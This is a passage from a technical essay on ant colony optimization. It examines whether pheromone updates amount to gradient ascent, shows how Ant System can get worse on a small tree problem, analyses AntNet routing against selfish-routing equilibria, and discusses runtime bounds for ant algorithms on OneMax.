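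### Where the resemblance breaks down

After deriving their algorithm, Meuleau and Dorigo write that it is "tempting to over-generalize" and see approximate gradient ascent in every ant algorithm. They add that the best ant algorithms also rely on heuristic information and local search, but think the gradient framework can accommodate both.

On the bridge, a small change to the choice rule can stop the update from resembling gradient ascent. If ants respond to the square of the pheromone, Ant System's average update favours the short branch only while that branch has more than three fifths as much pheromone as the long one. Below this level, the colony moves toward the long branch and F falls. The gradient for the same choice rule favours the short branch from any starting point, because its derivation accounts for the rule. Bliman and colleagues likewise note that an earlier model of ant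 dynamics has stable states on the wrong path when the exponent on the pheromone differs from 1.

Heuristic information can have the same effect. In the square of four cities, with equal pheromone and β = 5, Ant System deposited more on the diagonals than on the sides, although the best tour uses only the sides. Raising the short diagonal's pheromone always makes the best tour less likely, so the true gradient there is negative. Ant System gives the diagonal more because so many ants cross it, whereas the gradient update compares each choice with how often the ants would have made it anyway. (Researchers have also found a small tree problem on which Ant System's average solution gets worse without any heuristic information.)

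Rewarding only the best tour departs further from the derivation. The gradient estimate requires tours drawn using the current pheromone values, but a best-so-far tour may have been drawn using much earlier values and can receive deposits for hundreds of rounds.

When local search improves an ant's tour, published ant algorithms reinforce the edges of the improved tour. Meuleau and Dorigo show that gradient ascent would instead reinforce the ant's original tour, in proportion to the quality of the improved one. Ants would then become more likely to build tours that are good starting points for local search. Meuleau and Dorigo expect this to work better in some cases, for instance when good starting points are very different from the tours they lead to, but they report no experiments.

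*Beyond Static Priors* (2026) addresses the same problem in a system where a trained neural network guides the ants. Its local search repairs a tour only near the edges that the network's choices changed, so the final cost still reflects those choices. A simpler rule updates the pheromone by blending old and new values within fixed bounds.

### Stronger claims in 2026

Two papers from 2026 claim much more than Meuleau and Dorigo did. In *Isomorphic Functionalities between Ant Colony and Ensemble Learning*, Fokoué, Babbitt and Levental (2026) state as a proposition, without proof, that the pheromone update performs stochastic gradient ascent on the colony's expected reward. They describe the total deposit at a site as an unbiased estimate of its quality, but the total also depends on how many ants went there. If 90 of 100 ants take the long branch of the bridge, that branch receives 18 units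 of pheromone and the short branch receives 3.3.

They also call evaporation a form of regularization, meaning a penalty that keeps values small. This is reasonable if ants use the exponential choice rule, where shrinking all pheromone values makes the choice probabilities more equal. But under the proportional rule they use (α = 1), shrinking all values by the same fraction doesn't change the probabilities.

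A later paper in the series, by Fokoué and colleagues, equates pheromone learning over generations of ants with the training of neural networks. One of its theorems attributes gradient ascent to an update that contains only evaporation and random noise. Its main proof assumes that the average signal from the ants equals the gradient of fitness, which is what it needs to prove. This assumption fails even on the bridge. With equal pheromone on both branches, the average deposits per ant are both positive (0.167 and 0.1), but the gradient is positive for one branch and negative for the other.

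Another problem is that evaporation appears in the colony's equation but has no counterpart in the network's, so the colony and the network generally settle at different points. In the algorithm as written, the update multiplies the sites that contributed to fitness by the negative of that fitness, so successful foraging would remove pheromone from them. The simulations show matching learning curves, but Fokoué and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling would make any two steadily improving curves overlap, and they rely instead on the mathematics, which does not support their claim.

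Meuleau and Dorigo, whom the later paper does not cite, had already drawn a more careful comparison with neural networks. Backpropagation, the standard way to train such networks, also estimates a gradient from random samples. But a network's weights affect only its error on each example, while pheromone affects the chance of drawing each tour, whose length is fixed.

### An average that the program never computes

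The gradient version computes a tour's length once, after the ant's last move, as in Ant System. The update uses this length to scale both the increases and the decreases in pheromone at every city where the ant had a choice.

Replacing 1/L with −L in that update is enough to switch the colony from path B to path A. The step size and the number of ants affect how quickly and reliably it gets there, but not the function it climbs. In Ant System, the pheromone exponent and the heuristic information can also determine which branch the colony settles on, even though neither uses the length of a completed tour.

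The program never calculates F, which would require the length and probability of every possible tour. F depends on the measure of quality, the choice rule, the pheromone model and the map, so no single component contains it. With the gradient update, a designer can write down the formula for F before the run starts and know that each small step will increase F on average.

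## A tree problem on which Ant System gets worse

A gradient step raises the average quality of the colony's solutions if it is small and accurate enough. Ant System has no such guarantee, and on some problems its solutions get worse as it learns. Blum and Dorigo (2005) studied why this happens in *Search bias in ant colony optimization* and called the decline second-order deception. It comes from a feature of the algorithm, such as the pheromone model or the way ants build solutions, while first-order deception comes from a misleading problem.

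### Four edges in a line

Their example is small enough to work through by hand. Five points lie in a row, joined by four edges with weights 1, 2, 2 and 1. The task is to pick two adjacent edges with the smallest total weight. This is a case of the k-cardinality tree problem, which asks for the lightest connected set of k edges without loops in a network. The problem is NP-hard in general.

An ant picks its first edge from all four, each with probability proportional to its pheromone, and then picks an edge that touches the first. It uses no heuristic information.

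| Pair of edges | Cost | Quality (1/cost) | Chance with equal pheromone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left outer and left middle | 3 | 0.333 | 37.5% |
| Both middle | 4 | 0.25 | 25% |
| Right middle and right outer | 3 | 0.333 | 37.5% |

An ant builds the worst pair only if it starts on a middle edge and then moves to the other middle edge instead of the outer one. Each of these choices has probability 1/2, so the ant builds the worst pair a quarter of the time, and the average quality is 0.3125.

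Each ant then deposits its pair's quality on both edges. An outer edge belongs to one pair, so its expected deposit per ant is 0.375 × 0.333 = 0.125. A middle edge belongs to two pairs, so its expected deposit is 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The middle edges therefore receive more pheromone than the outer ones, although the two middle edges together form the worst solution.

If m is the middle edges' share of all the pheromone, an ant builds the worst pair with probability m². That was 0.5², or 25 percent, at the start. The middle edges receive 60 percent of the first round's deposits, so if only those deposits remained, the chance would rise to 0.6², or 36 percent. In general, the middle edges' share of the new deposits is

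(2 + m²) / (4 − m²)

This is larger than m until m reaches √3 − 1, or about 0.732. At that point, the worst pair makes up about 54 percent of all solutions and the average quality is about 0.289. A program that picked one of the three pairs at random would average 0.306.

The evaporation rate affects only how quickly the averages reach those values. Adding heuristic information equal to one divided by an edge's weight, with β = 1, makes the problem milder but doesn't remove it, since the worst pair still rises from 11 percent to about 15 percent.

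### What happens in an actual run

These figures describe an averaged process in which the left and right sides always have equal pheromone. Blum's tutorial shows the decline in simulated runs with 10 and 1,000 ants, each lasting 2,000 rounds at an evaporation rate of 0.01.

In any real run, one side gets slightly more pheromone by chance. The averaged equations show that this small difference grows, because the two best pairs are better than the colony's average. At the low point, with an evaporation rate of 0.01, the difference grows by about 0.15 percent per round and doubles roughly every 450 rounds. Eventually the colony should concentrate on one of the best pairs and recover.

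On this problem, a larger colony stays near the low point for longer because it follows the averaged process more closely. Random differences between the sides are about ten times smaller with 1,000 ants than with 10, so they need about 1,500 more rounds to reach the same size. More ants help a gradient method because they give a better estimate of the right direction, but the direction they estimate here is wrong.

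Chen and Chen, in *Feedback Searching Bias and Measurement of Its Effect on Ant Colony Optimization*, report a much worse result on the same four edges, with 92.8 percent of 1,000 trials converging on the worst pair. However, their pheromone model has two values per edge, one for including it and one for leaving it out, and these values were not equal at the start. A middle edge started with 7/12 for inclusion and 1/3 for exclusion, and an outer edge with the reverse. If ants discard invalid combinations, these starting values alone make the worst pair about 60 percent of the valid combinations they build.

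Their model may also make recovery harder. Once most ants build the middle pair, an ant can switch to a better pair only by including an outer edge and excluding the middle edge on the far side, and both choices have become unlikely. In the original version, an ant only has to start on an outer edge, because its second edge is then forced. The 92.8 percent figure is therefore good evidence that an ant algorithm can settle on the worst solution, but it does not measure how far Ant System drifts from an even start. Chen and Chen also varied the difference in quality between the pairs, but their text and table disagree about which pairs they changed, so those results are hard to interpret.

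### Good edges and busy edges

Blum's tutorial traces the problem to two assumptions behind ant algorithms. One is that good solutions consist of good components, where a component is good if the solutions containing it have high average quality. The other is that, on average, the pheromone update reinforces good components more than others.

The four edges satisfy the assumption about good components fairly well. Each outer edge belongs to only one pair, which has a quality of 0.333, while each middle edge belongs to two pairs, whose qualities average 0.292. Outer edges are therefore the better components, and both of the best solutions contain one.

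The assumption about the update fails. With equal pheromone, 62.5 percent of the ants cross a given middle edge and 37.5 percent cross a given outer edge. The deposits add up over all these ants, so the larger number crossing a middle edge outweighs the lower quality of their solutions. Chen and Chen's definition of bias reflects this because it scores each component by the sum of the qualities of its solutions, not their average. The highest-scoring choices form the middle pair.

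Blum and Dorigo introduced competition-balanced systems to identify where such trouble can arise. An algorithm and a problem instance form such a system if, at every step, all the components an ant could add next belong to the same number of complete solutions, counting different construction orders as different solutions. Here ants can build the three pairs in six ways, two for each pair. Each outer edge appears in two of these and each middle edge in four, so the system is not balanced. Ants on a complete map of cities do form a balanced system, since every unvisited city leaves the same number of ways to finish the tour.

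Imbalance makes a harmful bias possible but not certain. The tutorial also cites a proof that Ant System does not have this bias on unconstrained problems, where any value of one variable can go with any value of another. In 2005, it was still an open question whether balance is enough to prevent the bias on constrained problems.

When ants use heuristic information, balance is not enough to keep Ant System from getting worse. The four cities in a square form a balanced system, and the short diagonal belongs to no more tours than any other edge, but with β = 5 most ants take it. If only their deposits remained, the chance of building the best tour would fall from 4.4 percent to about 2.5 percent.

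### Larger problems

In the tutorial's larger example of negative bias, 10 ants searched a benchmark network of 65 nodes and 125 edges for the lightest tree with 30 edges. The evaporation rate was 0.1, and the run again lasted 2,000 rounds. A likely cause of the bias is that an edge in a well-connected part of a network belongs to many more 30-edge trees than an edge at the end of a branch, just as the middle edges belong to more pairs.

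Blum and Sampels (2002) compared two pheromone models on a general scheduling problem and found that a model can push the search toward certain solutions more strongly than the update rule pushes it toward good ones. They warn that the chance of producing good solutions may then decrease over time. According to Chen and Chen, Merkle and Middendorf found a related effect in problems where ants put items in order, with early decisions biasing later ones.

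Constraints can create a bias before any ant has deposited pheromone. *Solution Biases and Pheromone Representation Selection in Ant Colony Optimisation* (Montgomery, 2005) describes construction as a tree of decisions whose shape depends on the constraints and on how solutions are built. In some problems, ants cannot avoid infeasible solutions, which break a constraint, and they find them more often than the number of such solutions would suggest. This is common where tasks or people compete for limited resources.

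Suppose an ant has two equally likely options at every step. It reaches a particular dead end after two steps with probability 1/4, and a particular complete solution after five steps with probability 1/32. The dead end is eight times as likely only because it takes fewer steps to reach. Changing the order in which ants consider the competing demands can help. Montgomery found that the usual rules for choosing this order generally work well, but that none guarantees a good chance of a feasible solution on every instance.

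### Remedies and their costs

Rewarding only the iteration-best solution removes the initial bias on the four edges. With ten ants and equal pheromone, the chance that all of them build the worst pair is less than one in a million, so one of the best pairs almost always receives the deposit. If the program breaks ties at random, all four edges have the same expected deposit, and random differences then lead the colony toward one of the best pairs.

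This remedy risks concentrating the search too early, as Ant Colony System and MAX-MIN Ant System do. It may also be weaker on a large problem than it looks here, because the best solution of a round still comes from a biased sample. If the bias keeps ants away from good solutions, the program will reward the best of the poor solutions they find.

A different pheromone model addresses the cause more directly. For the four edges, the program can store one set of values for the first choice and, for each possible first edge, a separate set for the second choice. The expected deposit for choosing an outer edge first is then 0.083, compared with 0.073 for a middle edge. After a middle edge, the step to the outer edge also has a larger expected deposit than the step to the other middle edge. If only the first round's deposits remain, the chance of the worst pair drops from 25 to 20 percent, whereas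 in the original model it rises to 36 percent.

This version needs ten pheromone values instead of four. For trees of 30 edges, keeping separate values for every partial solution would require far too many to store. Ants also could not use information gathered about an edge in one partial solution when extending a different one.

Designers therefore look for a compact model that suits the problem. Blum and Dorigo conclude that this choice is crucial and can help to avoid second-order deception. Montgomery developed a systematic way to choose a model and tested it on six types of problem. The suggested models generally performed well, with two exceptions. On the knapsack problem, where the task is to choose the most valuable items that fit a limited capacity, the best model seemed intuitively inappropriate. On a car-sequencing problem, the simplest model may be better than one that captures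 everything affecting solution quality. So even careful analysis does not reliably identify the best model, and a designer may have to test several.

A true gradient step keeps the original four values. With the exponential choice rule and equal pheromone, the gradient is about +0.01 for each outer edge and −0.01 for each middle edge, which is the right direction. Too large a step can overshoot, but to first order a step along the gradient cannot lower expected quality, because the expected gain is the step size times the sum of the squared gradient components.

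The main drawback is noise in the gradient estimates. For a middle edge, an estimate from one ant typically differs from the true slope by about 15 times the slope. Averaging the estimates from about 220 ants reduces the typical error to the size of the slope. Subtracting the current average quality, 0.3125, from every reward reduces the number of ants needed to about three without changing the gradient, but the program then has to estimate the average as it changes. Blum also notes in the tutorial that local search is harder to combine with this method.

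### A correct cost that does not steer the colony

The program in this example computes its objective function correctly. It adds the two weights after each ant's last choice, and the deposit rule gives larger deposits to pairs with smaller sums. The average quality under Ant System still falls from 0.3125 toward 0.289.

Penalizing the worst pair more heavily would not fix this. Whenever an ant reinforces an outer edge, it reinforces the middle edge next to it by the same amount, and the middle edges also receive any reinforcement from the worst pair. Even if the penalty is so large that the worst pair receives almost no reinforcement, the averaged process from an even start leaves that pair at about 25 percent of all solutions and never pushes it below that level.

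The pheromone model, which contains no costs, has a larger effect. If the first and second choices have separate pheromone values, the averaged process reduces the worst pair's share toward zero with the same weights and deposit formula. Using iteration-best updating instead of letting every ant deposit pheromone also changes where the colony goes. The deposit rule is the only component that uses the cost to guide later ants, but whether it leads them to lower-cost solutions depends on how many solutions share each pheromone value.

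## AntNet: routing without a central evaluation

The programs described so far run on one computer, which holds the whole map and can evaluate any finished solution. In a communications network, traffic changes constantly, and no node (a computer that forwards data) has complete and current information about the others. *AntNet* (Di Caro and Dorigo, 2011) describes an ant algorithm from the late 1990s that works under these conditions. The algorithm has no central step like the one that picks the best tour in Ant Colony System and MAX-MIN Ant System.

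The task is to route packets, small blocks of data that travel from node to node until they reach their destination. In AntNet, each node's routing table lists, for each destination, the probability of sending a packet to each neighbouring node. These probabilities take the place of pheromone.

Engineers usually judge a network by its throughput (the amount of data it delivers per second) and its packet delay. AntNet computes neither for the network as a whole. In the experiments, only the simulator running AntNet computed them, so that the researchers could report results.

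### One cycle

In the experiments, each node launched a forward ant every 0.3 seconds. A forward ant is a small packet. The node picks its destination at random, favouring destinations to which the node sends a lot of data. The ant waits in the same queues as the data packets. At each stop it chooses among the neighbours it has not yet visited, using the probabilities in the routing table and a correction that favours short queues. It records every node on its path and the time it took to reach each one. If its path forms a loop, it deletes the loop from its record, and if the loop took more than half of the ant's life so far, the program discards the ant.

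At the destination, the forward ant passes its record to a backward ant, which retraces the path through high-priority queues. At each node along the way, the record shows how long the forward ant took from there to the destination. Call this trip time T. The node keeps a running mean and variance of such times for each destination, as well as the best time, B, in a window of up to 300 recent trips. It then scores the trip:

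r = 0.7 · B/T + 0.3 · (U − B) / ((U − B) + (T − B))

U lies above the running mean by an amount that grows with the variability of recent trips. Suppose a trip takes 150 milliseconds. If B is 100 and U is 110, the trip scores 0.52. If the network has been busy, so that B is 140 and U is 160, the same trip scores 0.85. A node has no access to the best possible time, which depends on traffic everywhere, so it scores a trip only against recent trips from itself to the same destination.

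Another function then compresses the low scores and spreads out the high ones. Finally, the node raises the probability P of the neighbour that the ant used and lowers the others:

P ← P + r(1 − P) for that neighbour, and P ← P − rP for the rest

If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a trip through the first neighbour with a final score of 0.2 changes them to 0.6, 0.24 and 0.16. Under a literal reading, a trip that equals the best in the window scores 1, and the neighbour it used gets all of the probability. Ants can still reach the other neighbours because of the correction for short queues. The node also updates its entries for intermediate stops on the path, but only if the ant reached them quickly by recent standards.

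Even a slow trip raises the probability of its path, so the number of ants that arrive matters as well as their scores. Di Caro and Dorigo tried giving every trip the same score, which leaves only the kind of timing effect that real ants rely on. Performance was "moderately good", but they concluded that AntNet had to use the trip times to compete with the best routing algorithms.

Data packets choose their next node at random too, after a small adjustment that makes unlikely links even less likely. Di Caro and Dorigo report that using probabilities in the tables improved performance by as much as 30 to 40 percent in some cases.

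### Three simulated networks

The researchers tested AntNet on SimpleNet (an invented network with 8 nodes), NSFNET (a former US backbone with 14 nodes), and NTTnet (a Japanese corporate backbone with 57 nodes). They averaged the results over ten runs of 1,000 simulated seconds each. Before each run, every algorithm had 500 seconds without data traffic to build its tables.

The researchers compared AntNet with five other routing algorithms. OSPF was a simplified version of a standard Internet method with fixed link costs. SPF and BF repeatedly recalculated shortest paths from measured link delays, while Q-R and PQ-R learned travel times from the movement of data packets. The researchers also ran Daemon, an idealised algorithm that could read every queue in the network at any moment and recalculated the shortest path each time a packet was about to move.

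The table compares throughput. For the two backbones, it also compares the time within which 90 percent of the delivered packets arrived. Hot spots are nodes with unusually heavy traffic.

| Network and traffic | Throughput | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, one heavy stream | AntNet close to Daemon, PQ-R about 15% below AntNet, others about 30% below | Differences similar to those in throughput |
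| NSFNET, uniform | SPF and BF about 10% above AntNet | SPF and BF about 50% worse than AntNet |
| NSFNET, varying between nodes | AntNet, SPF and BF similar | SPF about 40% worse than AntNet, BF slightly worse still |
| NSFNET, uniform with hot spots | AntNet, SPF, BF and Q-R similar | SPF about 20% and BF about 40% worse than AntNet |
| NTTnet, all three patterns | All similar except OSPF | Rivals about ten times worse than AntNet |

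Di Caro and Dorigo claim superior performance for AntNet under all conditions, but with uniform traffic on NSFNET, it had lower throughput than SPF and BF, as well as lower delay. Whether that is better depends on how much the network's owner values throughput compared with delay, and AntNet has no setting for this preference.

The ants used at most 0.44 percent of the total bandwidth in these experiments. When the researchers varied the launch interval from about 0.006 to 25 seconds, a wide middle range worked well. Launching ants too often clogged the network, and launching them too rarely left the nodes with outdated statistics.

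The simulations left out link failures, retransmission of lost packets, and most of the congestion control that real networks use. The simulated OSPF was also weaker than the real one, in which network administrators can adjust link costs to suit the traffic they expect. The results are therefore good evidence that local scoring can route traffic well, but weaker evidence about how AntNet would have compared with the methods in actual use.

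### Fast for each packet, slow on average

Low delays in these tests do not show that AntNet minimizes the average delay. Suppose traffic can take either of two links. One always takes 1 second, and the other takes x seconds when a share x of the traffic uses it. The second link is faster whenever x is below 1, so a packet routed to minimize its own delay takes it. Once all packets are routed this way, x is 1 and the average delay is 1 second.

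If half the packets took each link, the average delay would be 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4 of a second. But this split is unstable if each packet takes the faster link, because those on the fixed link could halve their delay by switching. Each packet that switches slows the others on the variable link, and its own trip time does not include the delay it adds to theirs.

The outcome of individual choice is called a Wardrop equilibrium. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) defines it as a state in which all routes in use have the same delay and no unused route would be faster for a tiny amount of traffic. The price of anarchy is the ratio of the total delay in this state to the lowest possible total delay. Here it is 1 / (3/4), or 4/3.

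Individual choice still minimizes a function, given in *Network Congestion Control with Markovian Multipath Routing* (2011), that adds up each link's delay as its traffic grows from zero to its actual level. For the two links, this function is x²/2 + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1, whereas the average delay, x² + (1 − x), is lowest at x = 1/2. The paper also notes that closing some links can shorten everyone's trip (Braess's paradox) and that finding such links is computationally hard.

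Di Caro and Dorigo place AntNet on the side of shortest-path routing, which they describe as based on "individual rather than group rationality". A rough calculation agrees with them. Let P be the probability of choosing the variable link, and let r₁ and r₂ be the scores for trips on the variable and fixed links. An ant takes the variable link with probability P and raises P by r₁(1 − P). Otherwise it lowers P by r₂P. The average change is

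P(1 − P)(r₁ − r₂)

Both scores depend on the same statistics, so they are equal only when the trip times are equal. On these two links, P therefore rises until all the traffic takes the variable link. This analysis leaves out random variation in trip times and the correction for short queues, either of which could change the value at which P settles.

AntNet's success on SimpleNet fits this account. The stream was too large for any single link, and AntNet spread it over three paths. Choosing the best path for each packet individually also spreads traffic once the best path becomes congested, so this result does not show that AntNet found the best split for the network. A result close to Daemon's does not show this either, because Daemon also sends each packet along the path that is currently shortest for that packet.

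### What convergence proofs cover

*Convergence Results for Ant Routing Algorithms via Stochastic Approximation* (Purkayastha and Baras, 2013) analyses a simpler ant algorithm by Bean and Costa. For each outgoing link, a node keeps a running average X of the delay to the destination and sends packets over that link with probability proportional to 1/Xᵝ. The exponent β sets how strongly the node prefers faster routes.

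The proof assumes that traffic cannot flow in circles, packets arrive at random at a constant average rate, and no queue receives more than it can handle. It also assumes that backward ants return instantly and update only the node that launched them, and that each measurement changes the running average very little. Under these assumptions, the delay estimates closely follow a system of differential equations. At an equilibrium of these equations, every estimate equals the true average delay.

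For parallel links between two nodes, Purkayastha and Baras show that, at a resting point, each link's share of the traffic multiplied by its delay to the power β is the same on every link. At most one split satisfies this condition, and it generally gives neither equal delays nor the lowest average delay. For the two links above, the condition is x · xᵝ = 1 − x.

| β | Share on the variable link | Average delay |
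|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.750 |
| 1 | 61.8% | 0.764 |
| 2 | 68.2% | 0.783 |
| 5 | 77.8% | 0.827 |
| Very large | Close to 100% | Close to 1 |

A stronger preference for the faster link makes the average worse here. With β = 0, delay does not affect routing, and the result is optimal only because an even split happens to be best.

Ignoring delay is not good in general, as one of Purkayastha and Baras's own examples shows. Three parallel queues can process 3, 4 and 5 packets per unit of time, and 2 packets arrive per unit of time. With β = 1, the shares settle in proportion to the processing rates. Using their delay formula, one can compare this with the two other outcomes:

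| Outcome | Slowest queue | Middle queue | Fastest queue | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant routing with β = 1 | 25% | 33% | 42% | 0.300 |
| Individual choice | 0% | 25% | 75% | 0.286 |
| Lowest average delay | 5% | 32% | 63% | 0.281 |

Ant routing does worse than individual choice here, although it did better with the two links, so the algorithm is not simply a compromise between individual and network-wide delay.

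A resting point is also useful only if the system reaches it. Purkayastha and Baras proved that the differential equations approach their resting points from almost any starting point, but only for parallel links where ants choose a link uniformly at random and data packets follow the delay estimates. For other networks, they showed that a resting point exists and ran simulations.

According to Purkayastha and Baras, Yoo and colleagues proved that routing probabilities converge to a shortest path on parallel links with fixed delays when ants follow the routing tables. The update Yoo and colleagues used belongs to the same family as AntNet's. Borkar and Kumar proved convergence to a form of Wardrop equilibrium for a related algorithm that changes its routing probabilities much more slowly than its delay estimates. None of these results covers AntNet's own scoring rule under changing traffic.

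### Pheromone from simulated queues

*Ant Backpressure Routing for Dynamic Wireless Multi-hop Networks with Mixed Traffic Patterns* (Erfaniantaghvayi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for wireless networks in which links fail and nodes move. The algorithm derives its pheromone from queues instead of trip times. From time to time, the nodes simulate traffic by exchanging packet counts, without sending ants.

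For each destination, a node adds its distance from the destination to the number of simulated packets waiting at the node. Packets move toward neighbours with a lower total. Suppose a node has 7 packets waiting and is at distance 3, for a total of 10. One neighbour is at distance 2 but has 8 packets waiting, so its total is also 10. Another is at distance 4 with 3 waiting, for a total of 7. The packets go to the second neighbour, although it is farther from the destination.

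The pheromone on a link is the net number of simulated packets that crossed it, plus a tiny constant. Real packets then choose links in proportion to their pheromone. Because packets from many sources fill the same queues, the pheromone reflects some of the congestion they cause one another.

Erfaniantaghvayi and colleagues connect the method to the network-wide problem of reducing the packets' total remaining distance as fast as possible while keeping every queue bounded. They argue that moving packets by these totals at every step is nearly optimal for steady traffic. Their ant algorithm only approximates this, because real packets follow fixed probabilities between simulations. The objective also differs from minimizing average delay, and no node computes either one.

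In simulations with 100 nodes, the researchers compared their algorithm with two conventional ant methods and with direct queue-based routing. With a moderate steady load and varying bursts, their algorithm delivered 97.1 percent of the steady traffic, compared with 95.8 and 95.2 percent for the conventional ant methods and 96.8 percent for direct queue-based routing. Its advantage over direct queue-based routing was larger for very light bursts, where it delivered 97.5 percent of the packets, compared with 90.6 percent for the direct method.

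Under heavy steady traffic, however, its throughput averaged only 84.4 percent of the direct method's. At the highest loads, it also did worse than the conventional ants that kept measuring trip times while data flowed. The simulation had to be repeated when nodes moved. After 60 nodes had moved and 80 percent of the original links had disappeared, the average delay was 37.2 time steps with a new simulation and 1,231.6 without one.

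### What a trip time includes

AntNet computes a trip time at every node that a backward ant visits, so a path of five links produces five trip times. Each node uses its trip time to update its own statistics and routing table. The update affects other nodes only indirectly, when packets follow the new routing probabilities and lengthen or shorten the queues elsewhere.

Changing the quantity that the nodes score changes where the traffic settles. On the variable link, each additional packet takes x seconds itself and adds a total of x seconds to the trips of the others. If the nodes scored 2x instead of x, the two links would tie when 2x = 1, which splits the traffic evenly and gives an average delay of 3/4 of a second. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* looks for router objectives that take such side effects into account, since the shortest path is the best choice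 only for a router considered alone. However, a node would need to know how steeply delay rises with traffic, and it cannot learn this from a single trip time.

The rule for queues also affects which paths AntNet favours, although it contains no cost formula. If forward ants used the high-priority queues and nothing else changed, their trip times would leave out most of the waiting that data packets face, and AntNet would favour paths that are fast when empty. Di Caro and Dorigo suggest using these queues for forward ants to get fresher information, with backward ants adding an estimate of the missing waiting time at each node.

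## Optimization pressure on a simple test function

AntNet's results depended on the networks, the traffic and the settings of the competing algorithms, so it is hard to tell how strongly the ants pushed toward better routes. Mathematicians avoid this problem by studying much simpler tasks, on which they can prove how many evaluations an algorithm needs. Their standard example is OneMax, in which a solution is a string of n bits and its quality is the number of ones. The best solution is the string of all ones.

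A person who knows this could write down the answer immediately, but the algorithms are allowed to use only the number that each evaluation returns. In an equivalent version, the target is a hidden string, and each evaluation returns the number of positions that match it.

### Measuring optimization in bits

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes a general measure, in bits, of the strength of an optimization process. Optimization power is the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of all possible solutions that are at least as good as the one the process found, so each halving of that share adds one bit.

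With n = 100, only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ strings is all ones, so finding it takes 100 bits of optimization. Finding a string with at least 60 ones takes about 5 bits, at least 90 ones about 56, and at least 99 ones about 93.

These figures hold only if every string would be equally likely without optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes this assumption explicit by including a default distribution in the definition. If each bit were 1 with probability 0.9 by default, the same optimum would correspond to only 15 bits.

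The measure also leaves out how much work the process did, as readers objected in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*. Four methods that all reach the optimum of OneMax, and so all earn 100 bits, differ enormously in the number of evaluations they need:

| Method | Evaluations for n = 100 | Bits per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Flip each bit once, in order, and keep improvements | 101 | 0.99 |
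| Flip one random bit at a time and keep the result unless it is worse | About 450 | 0.22 |
| (1+1) evolutionary algorithm | About 1,250 | 0.08 |
| Blind sampling | About 2¹⁰⁰, or 1.3 × 10³⁰ | Almost 0 |

Blind sampling can still gain some bits easily. The best of a million random strings has about 74 ones, which is worth 20 bits. All 20 bits come from keeping a record of the best string. The method puts no pressure on the strings it produces, so the millionth is no better on average than the first.

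The number of bits also does not show how hard a problem is. Suppose an evaluation returned 1 for the hidden target and 0 for every other string. Finding the target would still count as 100 bits, but no method could do better than trying strings one after another. In reply to a similar objection, Yudkowsky said that the measure covers only the size of the target, and that the difficulty of hitting it depends on the searcher. One reader later proposed distinguishing power, which describes the outcome, from effort or pressure, which depends on the search method. The number of evaluations is more useful than the number of bits for comparing ants with a single optimizer.

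### How fast any method could be

Evaluating a 100-bit string returns one of 101 numbers, so it gives at most 6.7 bits of information. Identifying one string out of 2¹⁰⁰ therefore takes at least 15 evaluations. *Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026), in which language models design algorithms and prove their running times in the proof checker Lean, describes a method that comes close to this limit for large string lengths n. It evaluates on the order of n/log n random strings and then deduces the hidden string from the results.

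The ant algorithms in this section discard most of that information. They use the number of ones only to decide which of two strings is better, and each comparison gives at most one bit. They therefore need at least about 100 comparisons, so no method of this kind can be much faster than flipping each bit once.

The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm is slower because it relies on chance. It keeps one string, copies it while flipping each bit with probability 1/n, and replaces the original if the copy is at least as good. If the string has i zeros left, the copy is better whenever exactly one of those zeros flips and no other bit does. The chance of this is at least i/(en), where e is about 2.718, so the average wait for an improvement is at most en/i evaluations.

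A random string of 100 bits is missing about 50 ones, and adding up the waits from i = 50 down to i = 1 gives about 1,220 evaluations. For large n, the total approaches e · n · ln n, which for n = 100 is the 1,250 in the table. Finding the last missing one takes more than a fifth of the evaluations.

### One ant and a record

Kötzing, Neumann and colleagues (2010) analysed ant algorithms on OneMax in *Simple Max-Min Ant Systems and the Optimization of Linear Pseudo-Boolean Functions*. A single ant builds one bit string per round. Each bit has a pheromone value p, the probability that the ant sets the bit to 1. All values start at 1/2 and stay between 1/n and 1 − 1/n. After each round, the program reinforces the best string found so far. A bit's value becomes (1 − ρ)p + ρ if that string has a 1 in its position, and (1 − ρ)p if it has a 0.

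At ρ = 1, every value jumps to one of its limits. The next ant then copies each recorded bit with probability 1 − 1/n and flips it with probability 1/n, exactly as the (1+1) algorithm does. If ρ is smaller, the same thing happens more gradually. Once the record has stayed the same for (ln n)/ρ rounds, all values have reached their limits, and theorists say that the pheromone has frozen. With n = 100 and ρ = 0.1, this takes 46 rounds. (At ρ = 0 the pheromone would never change, and the ants would sample blindly.)

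These facts already give an upper bound on the running time. The record can improve at most n times. Before each improvement, the program waits at most for the pheromone to freeze and then for a successful mutation. Adding these waits gives a total of order (n log n)/ρ.

Kötzing and colleagues lowered this to O(n log n + n/ρ), meaning the expected time is at most a fixed multiple of n log n + n/ρ. Their proof uses the sum of the pheromone values, which equals the average number of ones in the ants' strings. Within about 1/ρ rounds, this sum gets close enough to the record to make an improvement reasonably likely, so the pheromone does not have to freeze first.

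The proof also relies on a theorem by Leon Gleser, which implies that, for a given sum of pheromone values, frozen pheromone is the worst case for finding an improvement. Suppose the record has 90 ones. If the pheromone has frozen, the values add up to 89.2 and the next ant has a 4 percent chance of beating the record. If the same total were spread evenly, with 0.892 on every bit, the chance would be 35 percent. Real pheromone values lie between these extremes, but the example shows how a slowly adapting colony can search better than the (1+1) algorithm.

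In experiments on strings of 200 to 1,000 bits, Kötzing and colleagues found that the ants reached the optimum faster with ρ at 0.5, 0.1 or 0.05 than with ρ = 1, and that the saving at 0.1 was 30 percent. This advantage depended on letting a new string replace the record when the two tied. When only a strictly better string could replace the record, ρ = 1 was fastest on OneMax. A likely reason is that accepting ties keeps changing the recorded string, which prevents the pheromone from freezing and preserves traces of several equally good strings.

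Slowing evaporation too far cancels the benefit. On strings of 100 bits, the running time grew almost in proportion to 1/ρ once ρ was small. A 30 percent saving is also modest by the standards of single optimizers. Randomized local search, as Roostapour and colleagues call flipping exactly one random bit at a time, saves about 63 percent compared with the (1+1) algorithm on long strings.

### Updating only after a success

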